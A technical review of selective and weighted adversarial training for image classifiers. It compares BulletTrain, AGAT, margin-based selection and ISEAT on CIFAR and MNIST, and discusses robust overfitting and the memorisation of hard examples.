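CE(clean) + w · CE(attacked) + 6w · KL, where w = 1 − p_y(x̂)

The rule resembles MART, but bases its weight on the network's confidence on the attacked image instead of the clean one. It also applies that weight to the adversarial classification loss and leaves the clean loss unchanged. Among the entries from five AI models, it did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST.

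## The case for attacking only the most unstable examples

GAIRAT runs ten PGD steps on every image, then gives most images a loss weight near zero. Selective adversarial training skips the attacks on those images, aiming for about the same robustness with much less computation. Whether it succeeds depends on how many images can go without an attack and how much computation it takes to choose them.

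### One selective training step

The program draws a batch, scores its images and picks a subset. It runs PGD on the subset, adds the loss on the attacked images to the ordinary loss on the rest, and updates the weights once.

The possible saving follows from a count of forward-and-backward passes per image. With K attack steps on a share ρ of the batch, and scoring that takes the equivalent of s passes, selective training is faster than standard adversarial training by a factor of

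(K + 1) / (1 + ρK + s)

Using ten-step PGD on only a quarter of the batch cuts training computation by a factor of 11/3.5, or about 3.1, if scoring the examples takes no computation. Attacking half the batch cuts it by a factor of 1.8. The factor is always below 1/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the batch attacked, because the weight update takes the same computation no matter how few images the program attacks.

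### Which images can go without an attack

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, sorted images into three groups according to the current model. The model misclassifies the first group without any attack, classifies boundary images correctly until PGD changes the prediction, and classifies safe images correctly even under PGD. On MNIST, training with seven PGD steps on every image gave a robust accuracy of 90.6%. They then withheld the attack from one group at a time and varied the number of steps for the other two. Robust accuracy never passed 40% without attacks on boundary images, and reached at most 89.2% without attacks on safe images. The best result without attacks on misclassified images was one point above the baseline.

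The last result seems to conflict with the experiment behind MART, in which leaving misclassified CIFAR-10 images unattacked drastically reduced robust accuracy. But that experiment left the same preselected images unattacked throughout training, while Hua and colleagues regrouped the images in every batch and began attacking an image once the network had learned to classify it. They also used MNIST, which is much easier than CIFAR-10.

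The MNIST experiment used ten PGD steps to sort the images, which in practice would use up the computation the method is meant to save. BulletTrain therefore predicts the groups from the clean image. It takes the variance of the class probabilities, which is low when the model is undecided, and makes it negative if the prediction is wrong. It sets the cutoff between boundary and safe images using the share of images that withstood the attack in recent batches. TRADES already computes the model's output on the clean image, so the score adds almost no computation when BulletTrain runs on top of TRADES.

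When training a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, BulletTrain ran ten PGD steps on the 28% of images it treated as boundary images, two on the 54% it treated as safe, and none on the misclassified 18%. Training was 2.2 times as fast as TRADES, which took 44.8 hours. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.4%, against 56.6% for TRADES, and clean accuracy was one point higher. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, the two models' robust accuracies were within 0.01 points of each other. Hua and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results.

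Without the two attack steps on safe images, training was 2.7 times as fast as TRADES, but robust accuracy fell to 52.1%. Attacking only the most unstable images lost more than four points, and adding the two steps recovered nearly all of that loss.

The same paper has perhaps the best evidence for selection, because it compares methods at equal training time. Using two attack steps on every image made TRADES three times as fast and gave a robust accuracy of 50.6%. Using three steps on boundary images and two on safe ones was equally fast and gave 55.9%.

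Removing the easy images from training entirely is a bad idea, at least on CIFAR-10. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed part of the training set once, early in a run of single-step adversarial training. Removing 60% of the images at random lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.6% to 33.5%. Removing the same number by loss, half from the highest-loss images and half from the lowest-loss (easy) ones, lowered it to 25.3%. Most of the extra damage came from removing the easy images. Removing only high-loss images was just slightly worse than removing images at random.

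Other pruning methods choose their subsets more carefully. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) derives its subset from a convergence guarantee, without changing the attack or the loss. *Less is More* (2023) uses 30% of CIFAR-10 as a compromise, although robust accuracy kept rising with larger subsets. Selective adversarial training avoids this compromise because it keeps every image and attacks only some of them.

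### Scores from the attacked image

In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) rank images by cross-entropy loss. They attack the whole batch with 20-step PGD, then run the clean and attacked copies through the network together. Only the copies with the highest loss, usually half, go into the backward pass that updates the weights.

This order of work saves little computation, because the attack accounts for most of it and every image has already been attacked. On CIFAR-10, 200 epochs took 19,771 seconds instead of 20,200, a saving of 2%. Robust accuracy stayed close to that of training on every copy, and clean accuracy rose slightly. A rival method that ranked images by learning stability took 39,971 seconds, because it needed an earlier training run to produce the ranking.

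In *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy*, Mirsadeghi (2026) also attacks images before selecting which ones to train on. In active learning, a model's outputs determine which data it trains on, often the examples about which it is least certain. Mirsadeghi measures uncertainty by the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely classes, and trains on the clean and attacked images with the smallest gaps.

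Selection is meant to improve accuracy more than speed, and it makes training longer. Mirsadeghi reports that it increases training time by an average of 3.3% for standard adversarial training, 8.2% for MART and 37.5% for TRADES. The TRADES figure may be too low, since the same paper lists mean times of 27.1 hours without selection and 52.0 hours with it. Averaged over several networks and datasets, selection raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 53.5% to 56.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.7% to 26.4%. The best saved models gained about as much under AutoAttack, but there was no gain at the end of training, when both versions scored 26.2%.

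Mirsadeghi compares the method with training on the full batch, rather than on random subsets of equal size, so the gain could come partly from using fewer images per update. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the number of examples kept had no clear effect. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.2% with a quarter of the batch and 35.1% with three quarters, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. With TRADES, the same increase in examples raised accuracy from 29.0% to 36.0%.

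### Scores from the clean image

A score computed before the attack can save far more. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, use the logit margin M(x) of the clean image. Each image gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / (|M(x)| + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program draws a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities in proportion to these weights. Because the formula uses the absolute margin, an image that the model confidently misclassifies is unlikely to come up. Ranking by cross-entropy loss would put the same image first. This makes the margin rule less likely to spend attacks on mislabelled photographs, and it agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding on MNIST.

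Ye and colleagues also propose gradient matching. It compares the gradient of each image's clean loss, taken with respect to the network's weights, with the average gradient of the batch:

sim(x) = ⟨g(x), ḡ⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖ḡ‖)

The method is most likely to attack images whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the batch average, and it never attacks those with negative similarity. This score favours images that are typical of the batch, which need not be unstable. It also requires a separate gradient for each image, whereas an ordinary backward pass computes only their sum.

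On CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the batch attacked, the margin rule gave 40.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 32.2% for gradient matching and 30.2% for random selection. Full PGD training gave 38.0%. On MNIST, the margin rule gave 91.3% and full training gave 91.1%.

A selective method might beat full training partly because it gives the selected images more weight in the loss. Ye and colleagues average the adversarial loss over only the selected images, then add the clean loss over the whole batch. When they select a quarter of the batch, each selected image has four times the weight in the adversarial term that it would have in a batch-wide average.

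The figures also need some caution. A network that Ye and colleagues trained without attacks scored 11.6% under their PGD test on CIFAR-10, at a budget where such networks normally score about zero, so the test attack was probably weaker than its 40 steps suggest. Their setup lists AutoAttack, but they report no results for it.

In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) choose which images to attack before adversarial training begins. They first train an ordinary classifier, record the entropy of its output on each image at several epochs, and average the results for each image. They then attack only the images with the highest average entropy during adversarial training.

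This strict separation lets researchers see how far robustness spreads. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat images, and robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from almost nothing to 37.8%. When they attacked only cars, an easier class, it rose to 17.1%.

Selecting individual images worked better than selecting whole classes. Losch and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, and the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

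| Share of training images attacked, hardest first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Halving the number of attacks lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points, and training with a tenth of the attacks still achieved three quarters of the robust accuracy reached with all of them. Robustness learned on some images clearly carries over to others, which any selective method requires.

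### AGAT and its stability score

AGAT (augmentation-guided adversarial training) is the method that Asante and colleagues built on their objection to scores taken at a single point. It compares the model's output on an image with its output on a randomly altered copy that should keep the same label. The alterations come from an existing set called IDBH and include horizontal flips, shifted crops, changes of shape and erased patches. With x̃ for the altered copy, the augmentation-based local stability score is

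ALS(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η)

The numerator is the change in the logits, the denominator is the change in the pixels, and η is a small constant. Despite the name, a high score means an unstable image.

For a batch of 128 and a selection ratio of 20%, one training step runs as follows. The program makes one altered copy of each of the 128 photographs, runs the originals and the copies through the network, and computes 128 scores. It attacks the 26 originals with the highest scores, using ten steps of PGD, and leaves the other 102 as they are. The loss is

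(1/128) · [ Σ over the 26 of L(x + δ, y) + λ · Σ over the 102 of L(x, y) ]

where λ sets the weight of the clean images. The altered copies serve only to compute the scores. They do not enter the loss, and PGD starts from the original photographs. This matters because training on IDBH images can itself improve robustness, and in the published algorithm AGAT's results cannot come from that.

The score doesn't use the label, so it doesn't measure whether a change in the logits threatens the prediction. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the score goes up but the class probabilities don't change. The score also depends on which alteration the program draws. For example, a nearly symmetrical photograph changes little when flipped, so the denominator of its score is small.

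Asante and colleagues checked the spread of the scores on CIFAR-10. At epoch 12, the median was 0.22, the 90th percentile 0.42 and the 99th percentile 0.66, and the top 30% included images from every class. The scores therefore vary between images, but this doesn't establish that the highest-scoring images are the easiest to attack.

### What the two theorems establish

The objection to scores computed at the input itself rests on Theorem 1, which shows that the margin can be arbitrarily large and the loss arbitrarily small at a point where the output is arbitrarily steep.

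The result shows only that such points can exist, and one specially built classifier is enough to prove that. The case for AGAT depends on these points being common among real training images, and Asante and colleagues don't count them. They could have reported how often PGD flips images with large margins, or how far the ALS and margin rankings disagree. Hua and colleagues found that their score, computed at the clean image alone, mostly put misclassified, boundary and safe images in the right order, though the boundary and safe groups overlapped.

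The linear classifier in the proof is weak evidence for ALS. Its output is equally steep everywhere, so the margin ranks points perfectly by their distance from the boundary. A point's ALS score (leaving out η) is n · |cos φ|, where n is the slope and φ is the angle between the direction of the alteration and the direction in which the logits change. This score depends on the random alteration, not on the point's distance from the boundary.

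Theorem 2 links the score to the local Lipschitz constant:

ALS(x) ≤ L_x(ε), if x̃ differs from x and lies within ε of it

The constant is the largest ratio over all the pairs of points, and the image and its altered copy are one of those pairs. Since η only lowers the score, the score cannot exceed the constant. A high score therefore proves that the output is steep somewhere nearby, but a low score does not rule this out, because the alteration may not have followed the steep direction. ALS can therefore miss unstable images, just as a margin can.

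The condition on x̃ is the larger problem. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 allows each colour value to change by at most 8 out of 255. Flipping a photograph replaces each pixel with the one on the opposite side, and erasing a patch can turn a white area black. Suppose a flip changes the colour values by 51 on average. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the altered copy is then at least 11 away from the original in the Euclidean norm, while the largest perturbation within the budget has a length of 1.7.

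For the alterations that AGAT uses, the theorem gives no guarantee about the neighbourhood that PGD searches. The theorem would hold for a ball large enough to contain the flipped image, but that ball would also contain images that no attacker within the budget could produce, and the steep region might lie among those. ALS may still be a useful score, because it measures how much the network's output depends on details such as left-right orientation, and images that the network has learned poorly may well score high.

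### AGAT's results

Asante and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a PreActResNet-18 for the other datasets. Tiny-ImageNet-200 has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over three runs.

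| Dataset | Full PGD | Random, 20% | Margin rule, 20% | AGAT, 20% | AGAT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 93.9% | 97.3% / 91.8% | 98.8% / 91.6% | 98.8% / 93.5% | 98.9% / 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% / 36.1% | 71.4% / 32.0% | 73.6% / 31.9% | 74.4% / 38.5% | 76.8% / 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.5% / 14.2% | 42.3% / 10.2% | 42.0% / 12.8% | 47.6% / 18.3% | 49.2% / 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-200 | 37.2% / 8.8% | 29.0% / 8.8% | 31.2% / 5.9% | 38.7% / 12.9% | 40.7% / 13.7% |

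AGAT nearly matches full PGD on MNIST and beats it on the other three datasets, in both clean and robust accuracy. It also beats selecting the same number of examples at random on all four datasets, by 6.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This second comparison better isolates the value of the ranking. The tests do not include AutoAttack.

The baselines are weak, however. Without any attacks, the PreActResNet-18 reached only 83.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Kaufmann and colleagues report 91% for the same architecture. Their single-step adversarial training on the full dataset scored 44.6% under AutoAttack, well above AGAT's 38.5% under an easier test. Asante and colleagues analyse models saved at epochs 8, 12 and 16, so the runs may have been short. A method that leads early in training can lose that lead once every method is trained to its best result.

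The random baseline's results are also odd. Its clean accuracy is lower than full PGD's on all four datasets, although it trains on four unaltered images for every attacked one. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues and in BulletTrain. Ye and colleagues' random baseline also had lower clean accuracy than full PGD on CIFAR-10, at 71.3% against 78.7%. In Asante and colleagues' tests, random selection was also less robust with 30% of the batch attacked than with 20% on every dataset except MNIST, where the two were nearly equal on average.

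### Whether the ranking matters

Losch and colleagues compared the hardest images with random ones more thoroughly and got a different result. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a random subset gave about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the hardest images, at every subset size. Choosing the easiest images gave much lower accuracy. They suspect that the variety of images in the subset matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary.

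The choice of score for selecting examples made little difference. With half of CIFAR-100 attacked, entropy gave a robust accuracy of 38.0%, BulletTrain's signed variance gave 38.1%, and a score based on gradient variance gave 38.8%.

Attacking only the hardest images during training can destroy robustness. When Losch and colleagues switched to the usual budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm and attacked only the hardest 10% of images, robust accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did not collapse when they attacked random or easy subsets of the same size. The collapse resembled the catastrophic overfitting that single-step training can cause, and using more, smaller PGD steps reduced it but did not eliminate it.

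These results don't directly refute AGAT, because Losch and colleagues fixed their subset for the whole run, whereas AGAT selects again in every batch, so its selection can adapt as the model changes. AGAT's random alterations also vary the selection between epochs, which may protect it from the collapse, but choosing a new random subset for each batch would vary it more. Losch and colleagues' evidence on random selection is stronger than AGAT's because they trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack. A convincing case for AGAT's ranking would need a random baseline trained to the same standard.

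### The time each method saves

The table compares training times with and without selection. The papers used different hardware, so only the last column is comparable between rows. Losch and colleagues give no times, so their row is an estimate in forward-and-backward passes per image. It assumes the ordinary classifier trains for as many epochs as the robust one.

| Method | Images attacked | Extra work to choose them | Without selection | With selection | Change |
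|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 28% fully, 54% briefly | Almost none | 44.8 hours | about 20 hours | −55% |
| Mendonça and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100% | Attack on every image | 5.61 hours | 5.49 hours | −2% |
| Losch and colleagues, seven-step PGD | 50% | An ordinary training run | 8 passes | 5.5 passes | −31% |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25% | One forward pass | 256 minutes | 199 minutes | −22% |
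| Mirsadeghi, average | 100% | Attack on every image | 43.4 hours | 44.8 hours | +3% |
| AGAT, CIFAR-10 | 20% | Two forward passes | 18.7 minutes | 16.1 minutes | −14% |
| AGAT, CIFAR-100 | 20% | Two forward passes | 36.6 minutes | 16.0 minutes | −56% |
| AGAT, Tiny-ImageNet-200 | 20% | Two forward passes | 230 minutes | 114 minutes | −50% |

Only BulletTrain saves nearly as much time as you would expect from its pass count. Ye and colleagues describe their result as nearly a twofold reduction, but the time fell from 256 minutes to 199, a factor of 1.3.

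AGAT's times on CIFAR-10 suggest that choosing which images to attack can take a lot of time. Training without attacks took 3.25 minutes, and full ten-step PGD took 15.5 minutes longer. Attacking a fifth of the images should therefore add about 3 minutes, but AGAT took 16.1 minutes in all. The other 10 minutes or so presumably went on making and scoring the altered copies. Raising the share of attacked images from 20% to 30% added only 12 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, the same method gives an estimated total of 98 minutes, much closer to the measured 114.

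The large saving on CIFAR-100 depends on an unexpectedly slow baseline. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, and the images are the same size. AGAT took 16 minutes on both datasets, but full PGD took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. If full PGD had taken the same time on both, the saving on CIFAR-100 would have been about 15%.

Asante and colleagues also timed the margin rule at 99 minutes on CIFAR-10, five times as long as full PGD, although computing the margin takes just one forward pass. Ye and colleagues measured a saving with the same rule, so the slowness probably comes from the implementation. Asante and colleagues' timings don't include random selection, which needs no scoring and would have taken about 6 minutes by the estimate above.

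Attacks with fewer steps reduce the speedup further. With a single-step attack (K = 1), attacking 30% of the images makes training at most 1.5 times as fast as attacking all of them. Scoring the images with one forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of a full pass, reduces that to 1.2.

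## The case for shielding the model from its hardest examples

Weighting and selection both concentrate training on the images that are hardest for a network to classify correctly under attack. Some researchers think training should do the opposite. They argue that a network under attack can only memorise these images, fitting their labels without learning a pattern that carries over to other images, and that this makes it less robust on new data. Much of the evidence comes from the late stages of training.

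### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented it in 2020. A typical run on CIFAR-10 lasts 200 epochs and divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy climbs slowly on both training and test images for the first 100 epochs, then jumps on both when the learning rate first drops. Soon afterward, it starts to fall on test images while it continues to rise on training images until the end of the run.

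Robust accuracy can fall substantially before training ends. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a Wide ResNet's accuracy under A³, a strong attack similar to AutoAttack, peaked at 51.8% but was 46.1% at the end of training. With ordinary training, clean test accuracy fell only marginally after the learning rate dropped. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the model saved before the decline.

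Lee and colleagues also tracked the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest training images, ranked by how often the network got them wrong. Accuracy on the easiest images did not change after epoch 100, but accuracy on the hardest began to rise just as test accuracy began to fall. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked images by their average loss over training and found the same sequence. The loss on the easiest tenth fell fastest early on, and the loss on the hardest tenth fell much faster late in training, when test error was rising.

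The timing only suggests that hard images cause the decline. They are almost the only images left to fit at that stage, so the model would improve on them then whether or not they caused it. Experiments that remove the hard images are better evidence.

### Removing the hardest images

Dong and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their learning stability under attack, averaging the rankings from ten runs. They split the dataset into a stable and an unstable half, with the same number of images from each class. Adversarial training on the stable half gave high robust accuracy and almost no robust overfitting, in sharp contrast to the unstable half. In ordinary training, however, the unstable half gave higher clean accuracy. Images that help in ordinary training can therefore be of little use in adversarial training.

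The researchers also removed a growing share of the training images, least stable first, and trained a new network each time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they could remove up to 40%, 60% and 50% of the images while losing less than one point of accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared once about 30% of the images were removed, or about 50% with TRADES, while random removal usually left it in place.

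Kaufmann and colleagues found that removing high-loss images was slightly worse than removing random ones. But they ranked images by loss early in a single run and trained with a one-step attack, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested at the usual budget of 8/255:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
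|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. In the main removal experiments, the network trained on every image for the first 90 of 110 epochs, so the hard images had already contributed for most of the run. Removing about 20% of the images gave the largest benefit, and removing more reduced it.

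Those who favour hard examples can point out that this result depends on the size of the network and of the attack. Dong and colleagues found that removing the least stable 20% of examples helped small networks most, helped less as depth increased, and hurt a WRN-34-10. This fits the capacity argument for weighting, that a large network may be able to learn from images that a small one can fit only by fitting others less well. In Lee and colleagues' tests with perturbations limited to 2/255, removing the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy from 83.0% to 82.7%.

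The benefit may also depend more on classes than on individual images. The hardest images cluster in a few classes, mainly animals such as cats, birds and deer. When Lee and colleagues trained with TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of the whole dataset raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.2%. However, class imbalance can't explain the contrast between the two halves of CIFAR-10, because both had equal numbers of images from each class.

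Liu and colleagues don't recommend simply removing hard examples either. They trained on the easiest 10,000 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full 50,000. Adding harder images kept improving the network when they used early stopping, but led to overfitting when they didn't.

### Training on hard images alone

The contrast is much starker when a network is trained only on hard images. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 separately on random, easiest and hardest sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 1,000 images per class. The network overfitted on the random set but not on the easiest. On the hardest set, its robust accuracy on test images stayed close to chance, even when they trained for 600 epochs or changed the optimiser.

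Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment at several budgets, without balancing the classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at that budget. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Budget | Trained on the 10,000 easiest | Trained on the 10,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5% / – | 77.6% / – |
| 2/255 | 75.7% / 62.0% | 45.5% / 22.5% |
| 4/255 | 69.7% / 51.5% | 32.2% / 9.0% |
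| 8/255 | 61.6% / 39.6% | 19.9% / 8.7% |

In ordinary training, the hard images are nearly as useful as the easy ones, so most of them can't be junk. Even a small attack removes most of that usefulness. A plausible reason is that the network recognises these images by faint patterns that the attacker can easily erase or reverse.

Training on hard images alone is an extreme test, since hardly anyone proposes it. GAIRAT comes closest because its steep weights can give a few vulnerable images nearly all the influence in a batch. In a related failure, Losch and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell to zero when they attacked only the hardest 10% of images, although their network still trained on the other images without attacks.

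### Evidence of memorisation

To test for memorisation directly, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then tested both on attacked versions of those 5,000. The first network classified up to 100% of them correctly, and the second classified none. When they repeated this with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had never seen them still classified many correctly.

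The way the images were selected largely explains the figure of 0%. These are the images that networks got wrong most often even while training on them, so a network that had never seen them was almost certain to do badly.

Their experiment with random labels avoids this problem. They gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images and compared the final networks:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
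|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.8% | 46.1% |
| Random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% |
| Removed | 86.0% | 48.8% |

Robust accuracy was only 0.4 points higher with the original labels than with random ones, and it was highest when the images were removed. This is strong evidence that the network was learning little about robustness from these images. Clean accuracy, however, was 4.5 points higher with the original labels than with random ones. These figures come from the end of training, when robust overfitting is at its worst. In a separate comparison that did not use the final models, removing the hardest tenth raised robust accuracy by only 0.8 points.

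Lee and colleagues explain memorisation with a simplified model. Ordinary images have one robust feature, which the attack cannot reverse, and many weak features, which it can. Hard images have no robust feature. Instead, they have a memorisation feature that withstands attacks on the training images but not on new ones. With m ordinary and n hard images, adversarial training gives these two features the weights

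robust feature: m / √(m² + n²)

memorisation feature: n / √(m² + n²)

With 40,000 ordinary and 10,000 hard images, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. Adding more hard images shifts weight away from the only feature that helps against attacks on new data. The paper proves that robust accuracy then falls on both ordinary and hard images.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that hard images contain no robust feature at all. The predicted harm to ordinary images comes entirely from the classifier's bias, the constant it adds to every score. In the example, the hard images make the bias about 3% larger relative to the robust feature. The model illustrates how memorisation could reduce robustness, but it can't predict by how much.

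### Why attacks affect hard examples more

A second theorem from Lee and colleagues concerns how strongly each example pulls on the weights. For a linear classifier with score z = w·x + b and a correct label of +1, the length of the loss gradient with respect to w is

(1 − σ(z)) · ‖x‖

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the score into a probability. If all inputs have about the same length, the error term 1 − σ(z) determines the size of the pull. Take two correctly classified points at distances of 0.5 and 3 from the boundary, and an attack that moves each of them 0.4 closer:

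| | Point at 0.5 | Point at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error term without an attack | 0.378 | 0.047 |
| Error term after the attack | 0.475 | 0.069 |

The near point's error term rises by 0.097 and the far point's by 0.022, so the gap between them grows from 0.33 to 0.41. The theorem guarantees a wider gap whenever the attack is smaller than the average of the two distances, which is 1.75 here. In relative terms, however, the far point's error term rises more, by 46% compared with 26% for the near point.

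The calculation uses only two training points and a fixed boundary. It involves no test images and no memorisation, so it can't show that the near point's larger pull is harmful. It also assumes that the attack moves both points by the same amount, which need not be true in a deep network. Still, Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. As they raised the training budget from 0 to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed, while the error on the 10,000 hardest grew considerably.

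Linear theory can just as easily support the other side. Liu and colleagues prove that, if some boundary separates the classes even under attack, adversarial training of a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin. As with support vector machines, that boundary depends only on the points nearest to it, which is the argument for giving those points more weight.

Liu and colleagues go further and derive the error on new data. They assume that the data come from several groups with the same amount of noise. In group k, the two class centres lie at a distance r_k on either side of the true boundary, so a small r_k means hard examples. If a linear classifier trains only on group l, its robust error over all groups is

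R = Σ p_k · Q(r_k · g(r_l) − ε)

Here p_k is the share of group k, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The factor g(r_l) measures how closely the learned direction aligns with the true one, and equals 1 when they match perfectly. It is larger for easy groups because their class differences are less obscured by noise.

Suppose g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.6 after training on hard ones, and the test images have r = 3. The error rates are then 0.3% and 3.6% without an attack, and 4.5% and 21.2% with an attack of size 1. A poorly learned direction adds far more errors under attack than on clean data, which matches the experiments on hard images alone. But the theorem compares training on hard examples with training on the same number of easy ones, so it doesn't show that adding hard examples to easy ones does harm.

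For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, or maximum steepness, of the model's output. The bound grows with

γ = σ² + h² − C

where σ² is the part of the labels that the images cannot predict, h is the smallest range over which the output varies within the budget, and C is the training loss under attack. As training drives C down, γ rises, and it rises furthest for examples with unpredictable labels. Put simply, a model has to become steep to fit labels that do not follow from the images.

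They also estimated upper limits on the constant for trained ResNet-18 networks. At 8/255, the estimate was about 145,000 after training on the easiest 10,000 images and 5.7 million after training on the hardest. These estimates are consistent with the theory but do not confirm it, because an upper limit can be far above the true value.

### Smaller budgets and weaker attacks

A network can keep its hard images and still avoid the full difficulty of defending them. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed in 2019 to give each training image its own perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues describe the rule, which adjusts the budget in every epoch:

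- If the image withstands an attack at εᵢ + Δ, its budget rises to εᵢ + Δ.
- If the image does not withstand an attack at εᵢ, its budget falls to εᵢ − Δ.

With a starting budget of 8/255 and a step of 1.9/255, the budget for an image that fails three times in a row drops to 6.1/255, then 4.2/255, then 2.3/255. The budget for an image that keeps passing can rise well above 8/255. When Liu and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10, harder images ended up with smaller budgets (a correlation of 0.88), and test error rose little late in training.

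Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the same budget for every image but stops the attack early. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the number of attack steps varies so that each perturbation is just large enough to fool the model. If a point is 0.2 from a linear boundary and the attack moves it in steps of 0.08, a full five-step attack would push it 0.2 past the boundary, but the friendly version stops after three steps, only 0.04 past it. In a deep network, a full attack can push an image much further into the wrong class, so stopping early can make a bigger difference. Later that year, several of the same researchers published GAIRAT, which favours these same images instead.

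Both remedies protect vulnerable images from strong attacks. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, argue that this is backwards. They define an image's adversarial vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack:

AV(x) = L(x + δ) − L(x)

Li and Spratling found that vulnerability became more uneven over time in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training lowered the total loss partly by making some images extremely safe while others became more vulnerable. At the most robust checkpoint, an attack within the budget could change the prediction for about 20% of training images, while about half of the training images kept their prediction even when the perturbation was doubled. Li and Spratling conclude that the safe images already get too much protection and that the vulnerable ones need more.

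To test this, they took an adversarially trained network and trained it for ten more epochs with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch:

η · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f gives the logits and η sets the strength of the penalty. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 51.8% to 56.0%. The share of training images whose loss rose by at least 1 under attack fell from 12.4% to 0.1%. Stronger penalties did lower clean accuracy.

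Their full method, ISEAT, applies a similar penalty to every image, with more weight on the more vulnerable ones. It also perturbs the network's weights during training, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Li and Spratling compared it with published results for the same WRN-34-10 network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.9% | 53.4% |
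| Friendly adversarial training | 88.0% | 47.5% |
| GAIRAT | 86.3% | 40.3% |
| Standard training with AWP | 85.6% | 54.0% |
| ISEAT | 86.0% | 56.5% |

Friendly adversarial training gains two points of clean accuracy but loses six points of robust accuracy, so weakening the attack is a poor remedy if robustness is the goal. GAIRAT does even worse, so just giving vulnerable images more weight is no better. ISEAT beats standard training with AWP by 2.5 points, which suggests that the penalty adds a benefit beyond that of the weight perturbation.

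Two things help reconcile this result with the evidence on memorisation. First, the penalty pushes the network to give the same answer with and without the attack, but does not use the label. Second, the most vulnerable images are not always the hardest. If a network confidently misclassifies an image before any attack, the image's loss is already high, and an attack may add little to it. Lee and colleagues count such an image as very hard, but Li and Spratling may give it a low vulnerability score.

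### Softer labels for harder images

Another remedy attacks every image at full strength but trains the network to make less confident predictions on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues tried this in a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. They replaced most of the fixed label with a running average of the network's own predictions on the attacked image. This average differs most from the label on hard images, so the network no longer has to fit those labels fully. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.5% to 51.2% on CIFAR-10.

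They also tested the reverse of GAIRAT's weighting, in which each image's weight is the probability the network assigns to its true class under attack. An image with a probability of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.1. This gave 46.2%, better than equal weights but well below the result with softer labels.

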